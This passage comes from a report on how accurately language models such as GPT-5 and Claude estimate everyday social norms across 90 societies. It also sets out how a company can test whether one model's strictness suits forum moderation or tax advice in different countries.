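| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 | +0.32 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 | +0.64 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 | +0.19 | 82 |
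| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 | +0.44 | 58 |

Compression was below 0.5 for every model, so the models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. Allowing for chance variation in the survey raised it only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54.

The correlation across societies measures how well a model predicts which societies are stricter about a given scenario. Compression doesn't measure this. If people in three societies rate an act −1, 0 and +1, a model that predicts −0.5, 0 and +0.5 has the right order, and one that predicts +0.5, 0 and −0.5 has it backwards, but compression is 0.5 for both. The models' average correlations were low, from .23 to .33. Correcting for chance variation in both the survey and the models' answers raised them only to between .26 and .40.

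The correlation within a society is much higher. It measures how well a model orders the 150 scenarios for one society, from least to most acceptable. Most of that order is common to all societies, so someone who tested a model on a single country could easily mistake a high score for evidence of local knowledge.

The table reverses the sign of the study's offsets, so a positive number means the model overestimated strictness. All four models overestimated how strict people were, and GPT-5.4 had the largest offset, 0.64 points on a scale five points long. These offsets are errors in estimating people's judgments, and don't show that the models would judge the scenarios so strictly. An examiner who knows a model's offset can subtract it from the estimates, but this won't correct the model's ranking of the societies.

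The last column shows the percentage of people whose own ratings were further from their society's average than the model's estimates were, averaged over the 90 societies. Claude's figure ranged from 17 per cent in one society to 99 per cent in another. All the averages are well below those in the American study, although the two surveys used different scenarios and scales. Claude's small offset probably explains part of its lead, since its correlations are no better than the other models'.

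### Better on kissing than on talking

The models' accuracy about cultural differences depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged .62 for kissing on the mouth, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The other models ranked the behaviours in nearly the same order. A model asked which of two countries is stricter would have a fair chance of being right about kissing in a park, but would do little better than guessing about talking in a library.

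Eriksson and colleagues' second registered prediction was that models would be better at ordering societies when people tended to call the behaviour vulgar. Vulgarity was one of the three concerns that GSEN participants could name. The prediction held for all three models, with correlations of about .5 after the team allowed for how much societies actually differ on each scenario. Concerns about inconsiderateness were almost unrelated to accuracy, and concerns about lack of sense had a weak negative correlation with it.

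The team suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. This is plausible, since a travel guide is more likely to warn readers about kissing in public than about reading a newspaper. But the survey covers only 15 behaviours, and just three (kissing, flirting and cursing) had high vulgarity scores. For GPT-5, the relationship stayed at .46 or higher whichever behaviour the team left out, so it doesn't depend on any single one.

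Accuracy in one domain is therefore poor evidence of accuracy in another. If a bus company tested a model's knowledge of Turkish norms only with questions about kissing and flirting, it could miss that the model is badly wrong about how Turkish passengers feel about loud phone calls.

### Whether wealthier or tighter societies are easier

Earlier research found that models represent Western and English-speaking populations more accurately than others. In the GSEN benchmark, models made smaller errors for more developed societies, as measured by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation between development and error ranged from −.52 to −.77 after the team removed each society's overall offset.

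Two features of the survey data can explain most of this relationship. More developed societies tended to have norms closer to the average of the others, and their ratings tended to differ more from one scenario to another. The models predicted societies with either feature more accurately. When the team held both features constant, the relationship between development and error fell to between −.17 and +.15, where 0 means no relationship. It remained statistically significant only for GPT-5 and Gemini.

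The spread of people's ratings within a society probably matters because the models all rated acceptable scenarios too high and unacceptable ones too low. This made their ratings within a society 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as people's, which causes less error where people's own ratings are widely spread. However, spread and development are closely related (r = .71), so the analysis can't fully separate a bias towards developed countries from a better fit with how people there answer.

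Another measure is how much of a society's difference from the world average the models recover. If people in a society rate an act one point more acceptable than the world average, a model that recovers the whole difference also rates it one point higher. On average, the models recovered 18 to 29 per cent of such differences for Western societies and 26 to 44 per cent for Asian ones. Their smaller errors for Western societies therefore don't mean that they capture more of what sets those societies apart.

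Research on moral values gives a less favourable picture for non-Western countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Zewail and colleagues that compared older models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated how much people in Western countries cared about moral principles and underestimated how much people elsewhere did. Their estimates were furthest off for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models also underestimated concern for purity in most countries, so they might underestimate how strongly people object to sexual or religious violations. This is compatible with the positive offsets in the GSEN benchmark, because someone can care a great deal about purity without objecting to eating on a bus.

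There is little sign in the GSEN data that tight societies are easier for models to learn about, although their norms are supposed to be clearer. All four models were slightly better at reproducing the distinctive features of societies that scored higher on the six tightness statements, but the correlations, from .13 to .29, were statistically significant only for GPT-5 and Gemini. When the team also accounted for differences between the samples, such as the proportion of students, the relationship was not significant for any model.

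### What models assume when nobody names a society

Three of the four models made default judgments that were closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest. For GPT-5 and Gemini, naming the United States changed the average rating by only 0.11 points.

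The default resembles the models' profile of the United States specifically. Eriksson and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the models simply treat the United States as a typical country, which would make its profile close to almost any other. When they ranked the models' estimates for the 90 societies from most to least typical, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

But the models' defaults were not especially close to Americans' real survey ratings. When the team ranked the 90 societies by how close their real ratings were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. This can happen when a model's estimate of Americans' ratings is wrong. Suppose a model rates eating on a bus +0.5 by default and estimates that Americans would rate it +0.6, while real Americans rate it +1.2 and real Canadians +0.7. The default is close to the model's estimate for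 Americans, but it is closer to Canadians' real rating than to Americans'.

When no society is named, these models therefore seem to answer much as they do for the United States. Those answers differ from real American norms, so it would be misleading to say that the models have American norms. Someone who wants a model to follow real American norms can't rely on the default, and naming the country won't change the answers much.

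### Asking in the local language

Most of the GSEN prompts were in English, which might have understated the models' ability to adjust to a society. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. The correlations across societies rose by .04 to .12, with Gemini reaching .43, and the average error fell by at most 0.11 points. Using the local language also removed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall in how much the models' answers varied between societies, but all four models still made societies look too alike.

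More spread in a model's estimates isn't always an improvement, because the model can exaggerate the wrong differences. The team checked this with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey. When they asked about all four countries in English, the spread of Claude's estimates was 41 per cent of the spread in the survey. When they asked about each country in its own language, this rose to 80 per cent. But the share of the real differences that appeared in Claude's estimates stayed almost the same, at 40 and 41 per cent, so the extra variation had little to do with how the countries actually differ.

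GPT-5.4's spread also roughly doubled, and the share of real differences in its estimates rose from 21 to 36 per cent, although with only four countries this could be chance. Its spread did not increase on average when the team asked about all four countries in the same foreign language, so the extra variation seems to come from using a different language for each country. For instance, if a model gives higher numbers in German than in Turkish regardless of the country, Germans will look more permissive than Turks even if they are not.

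Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which shared an Arabic questionnaire, provide a test without this problem. On the team's measure, a model scores 1 if it fully captures the difference between the two countries and 0 if it captures none of it. The four models scored between −.02 and .10 in English and between −.19 and .06 in Arabic, so they failed to recover the difference in either language. This is only one pair of countries, and Saudis weren't asked about kissing, the behaviour on which models tend to do best. Still, the result suggests that a model may treat societies that share a language as interchangeable.

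### Naming the culture or changing the language

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared how the prompt's language and naming a culture affect models' answers. They put 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in 11 languages. Each language stood for one country, such as Dutch for the Netherlands and Hindi for India. They asked the models to answer sometimes from the perspective of "a human" and sometimes from that of, say, a Dutch person.

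The researchers measured how well the models' answers to each question matched the real pattern of differences between countries. The average correlations below are from the 2025 preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values*. The WVS figures cover the 23 questions on which countries differed enough for a comparison.

| Prompt | WVS questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no culture named | .23 | .10 |
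| Local language, culture named | .38 | .28 |
| English, culture named | .44 | .53 |

Naming the culture in the prompt helped more than translating the prompt, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. The researchers also correlated each country's full set of answers with the models' answers for that country. The two prompts that named the culture did about equally well on this measure, with average correlations of .57 in the local language and .55 in English. Translating the prompt without naming the culture was less useful on both measures.

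Even when the prompt named a culture, the models' answers usually resembled those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. When the researchers asked the models in English to answer as an Indian person, the answers correlated at .72 with those of real Americans but only .20 with those of real Indians. Asking for an Arab perspective shifted the answers away from those four countries, but they then matched Iranians (.67) and Turks (.62) better than Egyptians (.48), the intended target. Interviewers in Egypt hadn't asked about homosexuality, prostitution or sex outside marriage, so the Egyptian comparison uses fewer questions.

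The topics on which naming a culture worked best are similar to those in the GSEN benchmark. The models came closest to the real pattern of differences on the importance of religion and on whether casual sex and sex before marriage are justifiable. They did worst on the importance of politics and on some questions about science. Countries differ a lot on sex and religion, which makes the pattern easier to reproduce.

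Even when the models ranked countries well, they could understate how much the countries differed on questions about private life. One way to measure these differences is to divide the standard deviation of countries' average answers by the mean. For the models, given English prompts that named a culture, this figure was .26 on casual sex, .29 on homosexuality and .18 on abortion, compared with .49, .59 and .45 for people. The models understated the differences by roughly half, much as they did for everyday behaviour in the GSEN benchmark.

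Naming a culture can also lead a model to stereotype it. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe its ideal job as if it were Dutch, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. When answering as a Russian, Llama sometimes began with "Comrade". The stereotypes in these replies are easy to spot, but a model that stereotyped a society's norms would give a numerical rating that looked ordinary.

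The language a user writes in can also affect how a model speaks to them, whether or not it has an accurate picture of their society. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of more than 300,000 anonymised conversations with three versions of Claude from May 2026, in the 20 most common languages. Claude's replies in Arabic were warmer, with more polite phrasing, humour and affirmation, while its replies in Dutch were franker about shortcomings. Some of this contrast could arise because people who write in different languages may bring different problems. Anthropic did not measure strictness, but a user who confesses to fare-dodging might well get a blunter reply in Dutch than in Arabic. An examiner who collects free-text replies should therefore compare languages as well as named societies.

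### Disagreement inside a country

Every result so far compares averages, but people within a country also disagree. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) examined whether models represent the extent of this disagreement. They used cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that infers a group's shared answers from how closely its members agree. The method gives more weight to people whose answers fit the general pattern and measures how much of the variation in answers a single shared pattern can explain.

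The study asked ten models how someone from each of ten countries would answer 146 World Values Survey questions in 12 domains, using six wordings. It treated the resulting 60 sets of answers for each country as a simulated population and compared them with the answers of people who had taken the survey. In the table, a match means that the models' consensus answer equaled the human one after rounding to a whole number. The last column compares how much of the variation in each group's answers a single shared pattern explained, and a positive number means that the models agreed with one another more than people did. The first figure in each cell is for five ethnically diverse countries, such as Peru and the United States, and the second is for five more homogeneous ones, such as Japan and Greece.

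| Domain | Answers that matched (%) | Models' agreement minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100 / 80 | +.17 / +.18 |
| Corruption | 80 / 88 | +.23 / +.12 |
| Science and technology | 36 / 48 | +.20 / +.15 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34 / 50 | −.10 / −.22 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the right answers for the country but understated how much its people disagree. On science, the models agreed with one another, but their answers were mostly wrong. The ethical domain matters most for a tightness profile because it includes questions about how justifiable people find acts such as abortion and divorce. In that domain, the models matched people on half the questions or fewer and agreed with one another less than people did.

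Exaggerated agreement would matter to anyone using Uz's approach, which counts a society as tight when its members give similar answers. A researcher who used models in place of survey participants would make countries look tighter on religion and looser on ethics than they are.

The comparison is a poor test of whether models can describe disagreement within a country. The prompts asked how "someone" from a country would answer, and the most sensible reply is always the most common answer. Models that all gave it would agree with one another completely, even if they could accurately describe the country's divisions. A better test would ask what percentage of people would choose each answer. The matching scores also depend on the length of the scale, since it is easier to hit the right whole number out of four, as in the corruption questions, than out of ten, as in the science questions.

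### Why the estimates fall short

Eriksson and colleagues offer three possible explanations for their results. The models may lack information about particular societies, the prompts may fail to bring out information the models have, or the models may be bad at turning that information into numbers. They did not design the study to distinguish between these explanations, but some of its results make one more likely than the others.

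Poor use of numbers can't be the main problem, because models that simply avoided extreme answers would also understate the differences between scenarios, and these models exaggerated them. Stretching the estimated differences between societies wouldn't generally fix them either. On GPT-5's average figures, when the model estimates that a society rates an act 0.5 points above the world average, the best guess for the real difference is only about 0.28 points (0.5 × .27 ÷ .49). The estimates vary less across societies than the real ratings do, but they match the real differences too weakly to be taken even at face value. Doubling them would make the amount of variation realistic but the average prediction worse. Stretching might help with kissing or flirting, where the model ranks the societies roughly correctly.

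Poor prompting explains some of the shortfall, since asking in the local language improved accuracy a little. But asking more directly or using a different scale didn't change the main results. Letting the model reason first doesn't seem to solve the problem either. GPT-5 and Gemini reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.4 did not and Claude ran with extended reasoning off. All four compressed the differences by a similar amount. This is weak evidence, because the team didn't test the same model with and without reasoning.

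That leaves missing information as the most likely main cause. It would explain why models do better on topics that people write about, and why different models did poorly on the same scenarios. The models also seem to have little information about how norms have changed. When the team asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude got the direction of change right for 46 to 52 per cent of scenarios. Always answering that norms had become more permissive would have been right for 56 per cent. Gemini did better, at 65 per cent.

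Another objection is that the survey may be wrong instead of the models, because most GSEN participants were students, while a model asked about "people from Greece" might reasonably describe Greeks of all ages. To test this, the team asked GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students in 54 societies and compared its predictions with the students' own ratings. GPT-5 changed its estimates, but the correlation across societies only rose from .28 to .30. GSEN's national averages also agree fairly well with representative surveys on other subjects, with correlations of .73 for freedom of choice, .74 for gender equality and .85 for belief in God.

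These checks make it unlikely that the student samples explain the poor results, but they don't settle how large the real differences are. If the participants in one country came mostly from a single liberal university, their answers would misrepresent the country. The team's correction for chance wouldn't detect this, because it compares two halves of the same sample, and both halves would be equally unusual. Such errors would make the models look less accurate than they are. But students may differ less across countries than older people do, in which case the models understate the differences between whole populations even more than the benchmark suggests. Measuring the real differences would require representative surveys of everyday norms.

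## Deciding whether one model can serve several societies

Naming a society in the prompt only partly corrects a model's strictness, so a company that works in several countries has to decide whether the remaining error matters for the model's job. For example, a model that misjudges how people in one country feel about kissing in public may still be good at helping them with their tax returns.

### From a profile to a decision

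The company should first name the use, because this determines which domains to test and what kind of answer to measure.

| Use | Domains | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating a forum | Public courtesy, sexuality | Which posts the model deletes and whom it bans |
| Workplace advice | Work, civic honesty | How it expects colleagues to react, and what it recommends |
| Mediating quarrels | Whatever people quarrel about | Whether its verdict changes when the other side tells the story |
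| Tutoring | Public courtesy, honesty about schoolwork | How it replies to a pupil who admits to cheating |

If the service already exists, a few hundred past conversations will show which domains come up. For each domain, the company then sets a tolerable gap between the model's sanctions and those local people would choose.

One way to set the gap is to work out how many decisions it would change. Suppose a forum deletes any post that deserves a sanction of 6 or more out of 10. A model with a strictness offset of +0.6 would also delete posts that local people rate between 5.4 and 6. If about 40 of every 1,000 reported posts are in that band, the forum would wrongly delete them, and its managers can decide whether that is too many. They should decide before seeing any model's scores, or they may be tempted to pick limits that suit the model they already prefer.

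The limits can be stricter in one direction than the other. A tutor that is too lenient about cheating may encourage it, while one that is too harsh may stop pupils from admitting it, and a school might worry more about one of these outcomes than the other.

A domain passes if the offset's entire margin of error lies inside the limits, and fails if the entire margin lies outside them. Any other result is unclear, and the examiner needs more scenarios to settle it.

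### Two models in two societies

The invented models A and B both had an average offset of +0.3 in the society where the examiner first tested them. Suppose the company expands into a second society, where people choose harsher sanctions than in the first for violations at work (by 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10), public courtesy (0.6) and sexuality (1.5), but milder ones for civic honesty (0.3). If the models answer as they did before, the examiner can subtract these differences from the old offsets to get the new ones.

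| Domain | Second society minus first | A, first society | A, second society | B, first society | B, second society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Public courtesy | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sexuality | +1.5 | −0.9 | −2.4 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| Civic honesty | −0.3 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Average | +0.575 | +0.3 | −0.275 | +0.3 | −0.275 |
| Mean absolute gap | | 0.75 | 1.075 | 0.3 | 0.575 |

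Both models have a mean gap of −0.275 in the second society, so that average alone would make them look equally suitable and only slightly lenient. The mean absolute gap, in which strict and lenient errors can't cancel out, is 1.075 for model A and 0.575 for model B.

The company wants to use one or two models to moderate a neighbourhood forum and answer questions about tax. For the forum, it will accept offsets between −0.6 and +0.6 in public courtesy and in sexuality. For tax advice, it will accept offsets between 0 and +1 in civic honesty. It doesn't want the model to be more relaxed about tax evasion than the public is, but it will accept some extra severity as long as people with undeclared income still feel able to ask how to put things right. Every offset has a margin of error of ±0.25.

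| Tool and domain | Limits | A, first / second society | B, first / second society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, public courtesy | −0.6 to +0.6 | Unclear / pass | Pass / pass |
| Forum, sexuality | −0.6 to +0.6 | Fail / fail | Pass / fail |
| Tax advice, civic honesty | 0 to +1 | Unclear / fail | Pass / pass |

Model B can give tax advice in both societies without adjustment. It can also moderate the forum in the first society, but in the second it would leave up many posts about sex that local people would want removed. Model A is unsuitable for either tool, although a bus company in the second society could use it to handle complaints about noise.

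Relying on the mean absolute gap would have misled the company here. Model B's mean of 0.575 is within the forum's limit of 0.6, but its gap on sexuality is twice that limit.

A better model wouldn't solve the forum's problem either. The two societies differ by 1.5 points on sexuality, so even the best default, halfway between them, would miss each by 0.75. In general, one default can suit several societies only if the strictest and the most lenient differ by no more than the width of the tolerable range. Real societies can differ by as much as the two in this example. The gap in permissiveness between Ethiopia and Sweden that the GSEN team linked to moral individualism is equivalent to 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If sanctions differ as much, a default halfway between the two countries would miss each by 0.9.

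### Remedies and their costs

Keeping one default takes the least work, since the company writes and tests only one set of instructions, and people in different countries get the same answer. It serves worst the societies whose norms are furthest from the default. Models' defaults tend to resemble how the models describe the United States, so the same societies will often be worst served in every domain.

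Naming the society takes one line in the system prompt. In the GSEN benchmark, this closed 18 to 44 per cent of societies' differences from the world average. If it closed the same share of the 1.5-point difference on sexuality, model B's offset in the second society would shrink from −1.2 to between −0.93 and −0.54. Even −0.54 is too close to the limit to pass with a margin of error of 0.25. This estimate is rough because the benchmark measured predictions about everyday behaviour, not the model's own sanctions.

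The company can also write local rules into the system prompt, such as "Remove posts that describe sexual acts". This changes the model's behavior directly and doesn't require it to have any information about the society. But someone who knows the society has to write the rules, translate them and keep them up to date. Rules also can't cover everything. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on examples of an implicit norm but can't state it in a standard form. A company could list obscene words more easily than it could explain when a compliment becomes leering.

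User settings let each person choose how strict the model should be, which suits private advice better than shared spaces. Leibo and colleagues argue that two friends can change what is appropriate between them, for example by taking turns to pay for dinner, but that one person acting alone can't change what is appropriate among strangers. A forum member could therefore choose which posts to hide from their own screen, but not whether other members get banned. Settings also let people opt out of local norms they disagree with. However, many users may never open the settings, and some may choose leniency mainly to avoid hearing that they were wrong.

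Separate tuning means training a version of the model for each society. It might capture norms that are hard to write down, but it requires many local ratings, and the company has to check that training on sexuality hasn't changed the model's behavior in the other domains. A company serving ten societies would have to test ten profiles whenever the developer released a new base model. Separate tuning is hard to justify unless the service is large and written rules have already failed.

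A model that gives advice can describe local reactions without endorsing them. If a woman in the second society asks whether to move in with her boyfriend, the model can tell her that some relatives and neighbours would probably disapprove, and leave the decision to her. But this approach needs an accurate estimate of the local reaction, and it doesn't help a model that moderates posts, which has to either delete a post or leave it up.

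Finally, the company can have people review the cases in which the model is unreliable. If the forum in the second society receives 2,000 reports a day and a tenth of them concern sex, reviewing those 200 posts at two minutes each would take almost seven hours. The reviewers should come from that society, and two of them should judge the same sample of posts, because one reviewer may be much stricter than the average resident.

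For the invented forum, the most sensible choice is model B with written rules about sexual posts in the second society, plus human review of posts the rules don't clearly cover. The tax tool needs neither the written rules nor the human review.

### Showing examples instead of stating rules

Instead of writing rules, a company might give the model a record of past moderation decisions and hope that it picks up the local norms. Human moderators learn partly this way. According to Leibo and colleagues, they rely on written rules, common sense, and how the community has dealt with earlier disruptions.

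Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can work out a group's norms from interaction. They had a newcomer, Google's small Gemma 3 4B, discuss difficult exam questions with two OpenAI models that followed a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The OpenAI models shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed the rule, and otherwise answered "No response", so the newcomer could improve its exam score by learning the rule.

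A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten discussions largely failed to learn the rules, even with a much stronger Claude Sonnet model. It did considerably better with an added component that looked for the rule and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it, but the results varied widely with the type of rule and the model that ran the component.

The models also copied habits that the group's rules did not require. In one experiment, the only rule was to include a certain symbol, but the group's members had some harmless habits, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The components that followed the rule best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. This continued when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying.

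A forum that relied on past decisions could have the same problem. If the moderator who removed most of the sexual posts also disliked emojis, the model might start deleting posts with emojis. The experiment probably makes models look worse than they would on a real forum, because Wynn and colleagues chose rules that models could not have met in training, whereas a model already has some idea of what counts as an insult. Still, they point out that stating a rule turns the task into following instructions, which is a good reason for the company to write down whatever it can.

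### Whether people accept a machine as an enforcer

Even a model with the right degree of strictness might cause resentment if people think a machine should not punish anyone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, using representative samples totaling 2,658 people from the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the first experiment, British participants rated how socially appropriate it was for one person to split £10 with another in each of 11 ways. Half of them read that a person had chosen the split, and half that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought others considered appropriate and may not reflect their own opinions. They rated the same splits as less appropriate when a language model had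 chosen them than when a person had.

In the second experiment, which concerned enforcement, one player offered a split and the other could reject it, leaving both with nothing. People considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for that person to reject it. They also considered it more appropriate for a person to reject a machine's offer than another person's. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people apply different norms to machines that divide resources but are not opposed to machines enforcing norms.

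This is somewhat encouraging for automated moderation. But rejecting an unfair offer is a private response on behalf of someone with a stake in the deal, whereas a forum ban excludes someone from a community, often for an offence against somebody else. People might let a machine reject an offer but object to it banning someone. The evidence also comes from two wealthy English-speaking countries, so a company shouldn't assume that people elsewhere agree. It could run a similar survey in each society, describing a real sanction and varying only whether a human moderator or a model imposed it.

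### Why a model might match local strictness

So far, the example has treated distance from local opinion as an error, which is usually reasonable for a shared space. Members of a forum have to put up with one another, and a moderator whose standards they don't recognise will seem arbitrary. Leibo and colleagues argue more broadly that societies hold together without agreeing on values, because they have ways of preventing and resolving conflict, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. A model that ignores this sense could disrupt an arrangement that works.

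Matching is also a matter of respect. Leibo and colleagues warn that trying to align AI with human values can impose one group's values on others. If an American company's model tells people in the second society that their views on sex are prudish, the company is in effect exporting its own norms, perhaps without intending to.

A model that is too harsh could also make people think their community is more punitive than it is. In NormReact, models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. Someone who asked such a model how the neighbours would react to a divorce might expect hostility and keep quiet about the divorce. If many people did this, everybody would have less evidence that their neighbours tolerate divorce.

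People would find it hard to tell that the model was wrong. Wynn and colleagues note that human sanctions often consist of silence, avoidance or exclusion, without explanation. A divorced man whose neighbour doesn't greet him because she is in a hurry may wrongly conclude that she disapproves of him, especially if a chatbot has told him to expect disapproval.

No study seems to have directly tested whether chatbots distort people's beliefs about their community in this way, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The experiment on sycophantic chatbots suggests that a conversation can change how someone sees their own conduct. But in the 42-country climate study, telling people what others thought and did had little effect on their beliefs or behaviour. The danger would be greatest when people can't ask anyone else, such as when a young person is afraid to discuss sex with their family.

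A lenient model can mislead people too. If model B assured a woman in the second society that nobody would mind her living with her boyfriend, she might believe it and lose her job or her family's support. Both errors are reasons for a model to describe local reactions accurately, but not to adopt them as its own judgment.

### Why matching can go wrong

An average can hide disagreement within a society. Suppose 70 per cent of people would give an unmarried couple who live together a sanction of 6 out of 10, and 30 per cent would give them none. A model that matched the average of 4.2 would be too lenient for the majority and far too harsh for the minority. Surveys can make the problem worse if they miss some groups. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, treats the World Values Survey (WVS) as a record of a country's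 mainstream views, not of all its views.

Matching also affects people trying to change a norm. Leibo and colleagues point out that a shared sense of what is appropriate can sustain bad behaviour as well as good. A model that repeated the majority's disapproval to every dissenter would make the norm harder to change, and it would reach far more people than a human critic doing the same.

Adapting to a society also risks stereotyping. A model matches its own estimate of the society, which may be a caricature, and it may apply that estimate to the wrong person. Someone who writes in Arabic could be a Saudi student, an Egyptian atheist or a Norwegian practising for an exam, and none of them has asked the model to be stricter about sex. Written rules avoid some of this because they apply to a service, and everyone who uses it can see them.

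The most serious objection to matching a model to local norms is that some norms should hold everywhere. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether domestic violence is justifiable. If people in some society answered that it often is, a model that matched them would have to be lenient about it. On such questions, the company should set a fixed standard and ignore the gap between the model and the local average.

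Deciding which norms belong on that list is hard because people tend to think their own norms are universal. The company can reduce the risk of making this mistake by asking who gets hurt when a norm is broken. A husband who beats his wife injures someone who hasn't agreed to it, while an unmarried couple who live together mainly offend other people's sense of what is proper. International human rights agreements provide another check because they don't depend on the views of one company's staff.

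The case for matching a model to local norms is strongest when the model enforces the rules of a shared space and the offence is minor, such as swearing on a forum. The case is much weaker when the model advises one adult about their private life, because it can provide most of the benefit by accurately describing how others might react, without adding to the pressure on that person. A society's leniency toward violence or coercion is a poor reason for the model to be lenient about them.

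### What the developers ask of their models

A company that deploys a model has to work within the policies of the model's developer. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The revision is built around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes "following relevant social and professional norms", and OpenAI has added a default about following social norms.

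Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI reserves firm limits for cases where people need protection. A forum could therefore give the model its own rules about sexual posts, as long as they stayed within those limits. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the guidance on OpenAI's highest level of rules now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws. Laws differ between countries, so even a fixed rule can have different consequences in two societies. A tax tool would have to follow each country's tax law, whatever the public thought of evasion.

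OpenAI also tells its models to use context, such as earlier conversations and memories, to understand what someone wants. This could help a model notice which society's norms are relevant, but it could also encourage guesswork about a user's culture. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. This rule is a partial safeguard against such guesswork. Mowshowitz also quotes a warning in the revised Spec against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

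OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This reason for letting others direct its models also applies to strictness. It leaves much of the decision about local norms, and the responsibility for it, to the company that deploys the model.

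In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people from many different traditions could accept, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. This supports respecting local norms, but it doesn't require Claude to be as strict as the local majority.

The people who write a constitution have their own culture, and their models may reflect it. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood examined this by comparing Claude Sonnet's answers with data from 90 nations on 55 World Values Survey questions where countries differ widely. Pourdavood asked the questions both in survey form and as ordinary requests for advice. An examiner could usefully do the same, since a model might rate divorce neutrally and still lecture a user who is considering it.

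Reading a developer's policy can't replace testing the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and a model could follow a rule about "relevant social norms" while misjudging what those norms are.

### Retesting after each change

The company should repeat the comparison whenever the developer updates the model or the company itself changes the system prompt or local rules. The comparison should use the same instructions and kind of conversation as the real service, because the setting can alter a model's answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) is about how deployment context reshapes models' preferences and values.

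To save money, the examiner can rerun a fixed set of scenarios for each domain the service covers, and run the full test only if the results in one of those domains shift by more than two batches from the same model usually differ. The human ratings usually need updating less often, since even the larger changes in the GSEN comparison, such as the growing acceptance of crying, took about twenty years. An online group's norms can change much faster, so a forum should survey its own members more often.

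Each retest has to measure each domain separately. Suppose an update to model B raises its offset for sexuality in the first society from +0.3 to +0.9 and lowers its offset for civic honesty from +0.3 to −0.3. Its average is still +0.3, but it now fails there as both a moderator and a tax adviser. In the second society, its offset is −0.6 for sexuality and 0 for civic honesty. Both are on the company's limits, so the examiner would need more scenarios before the company could use the new version for either job.
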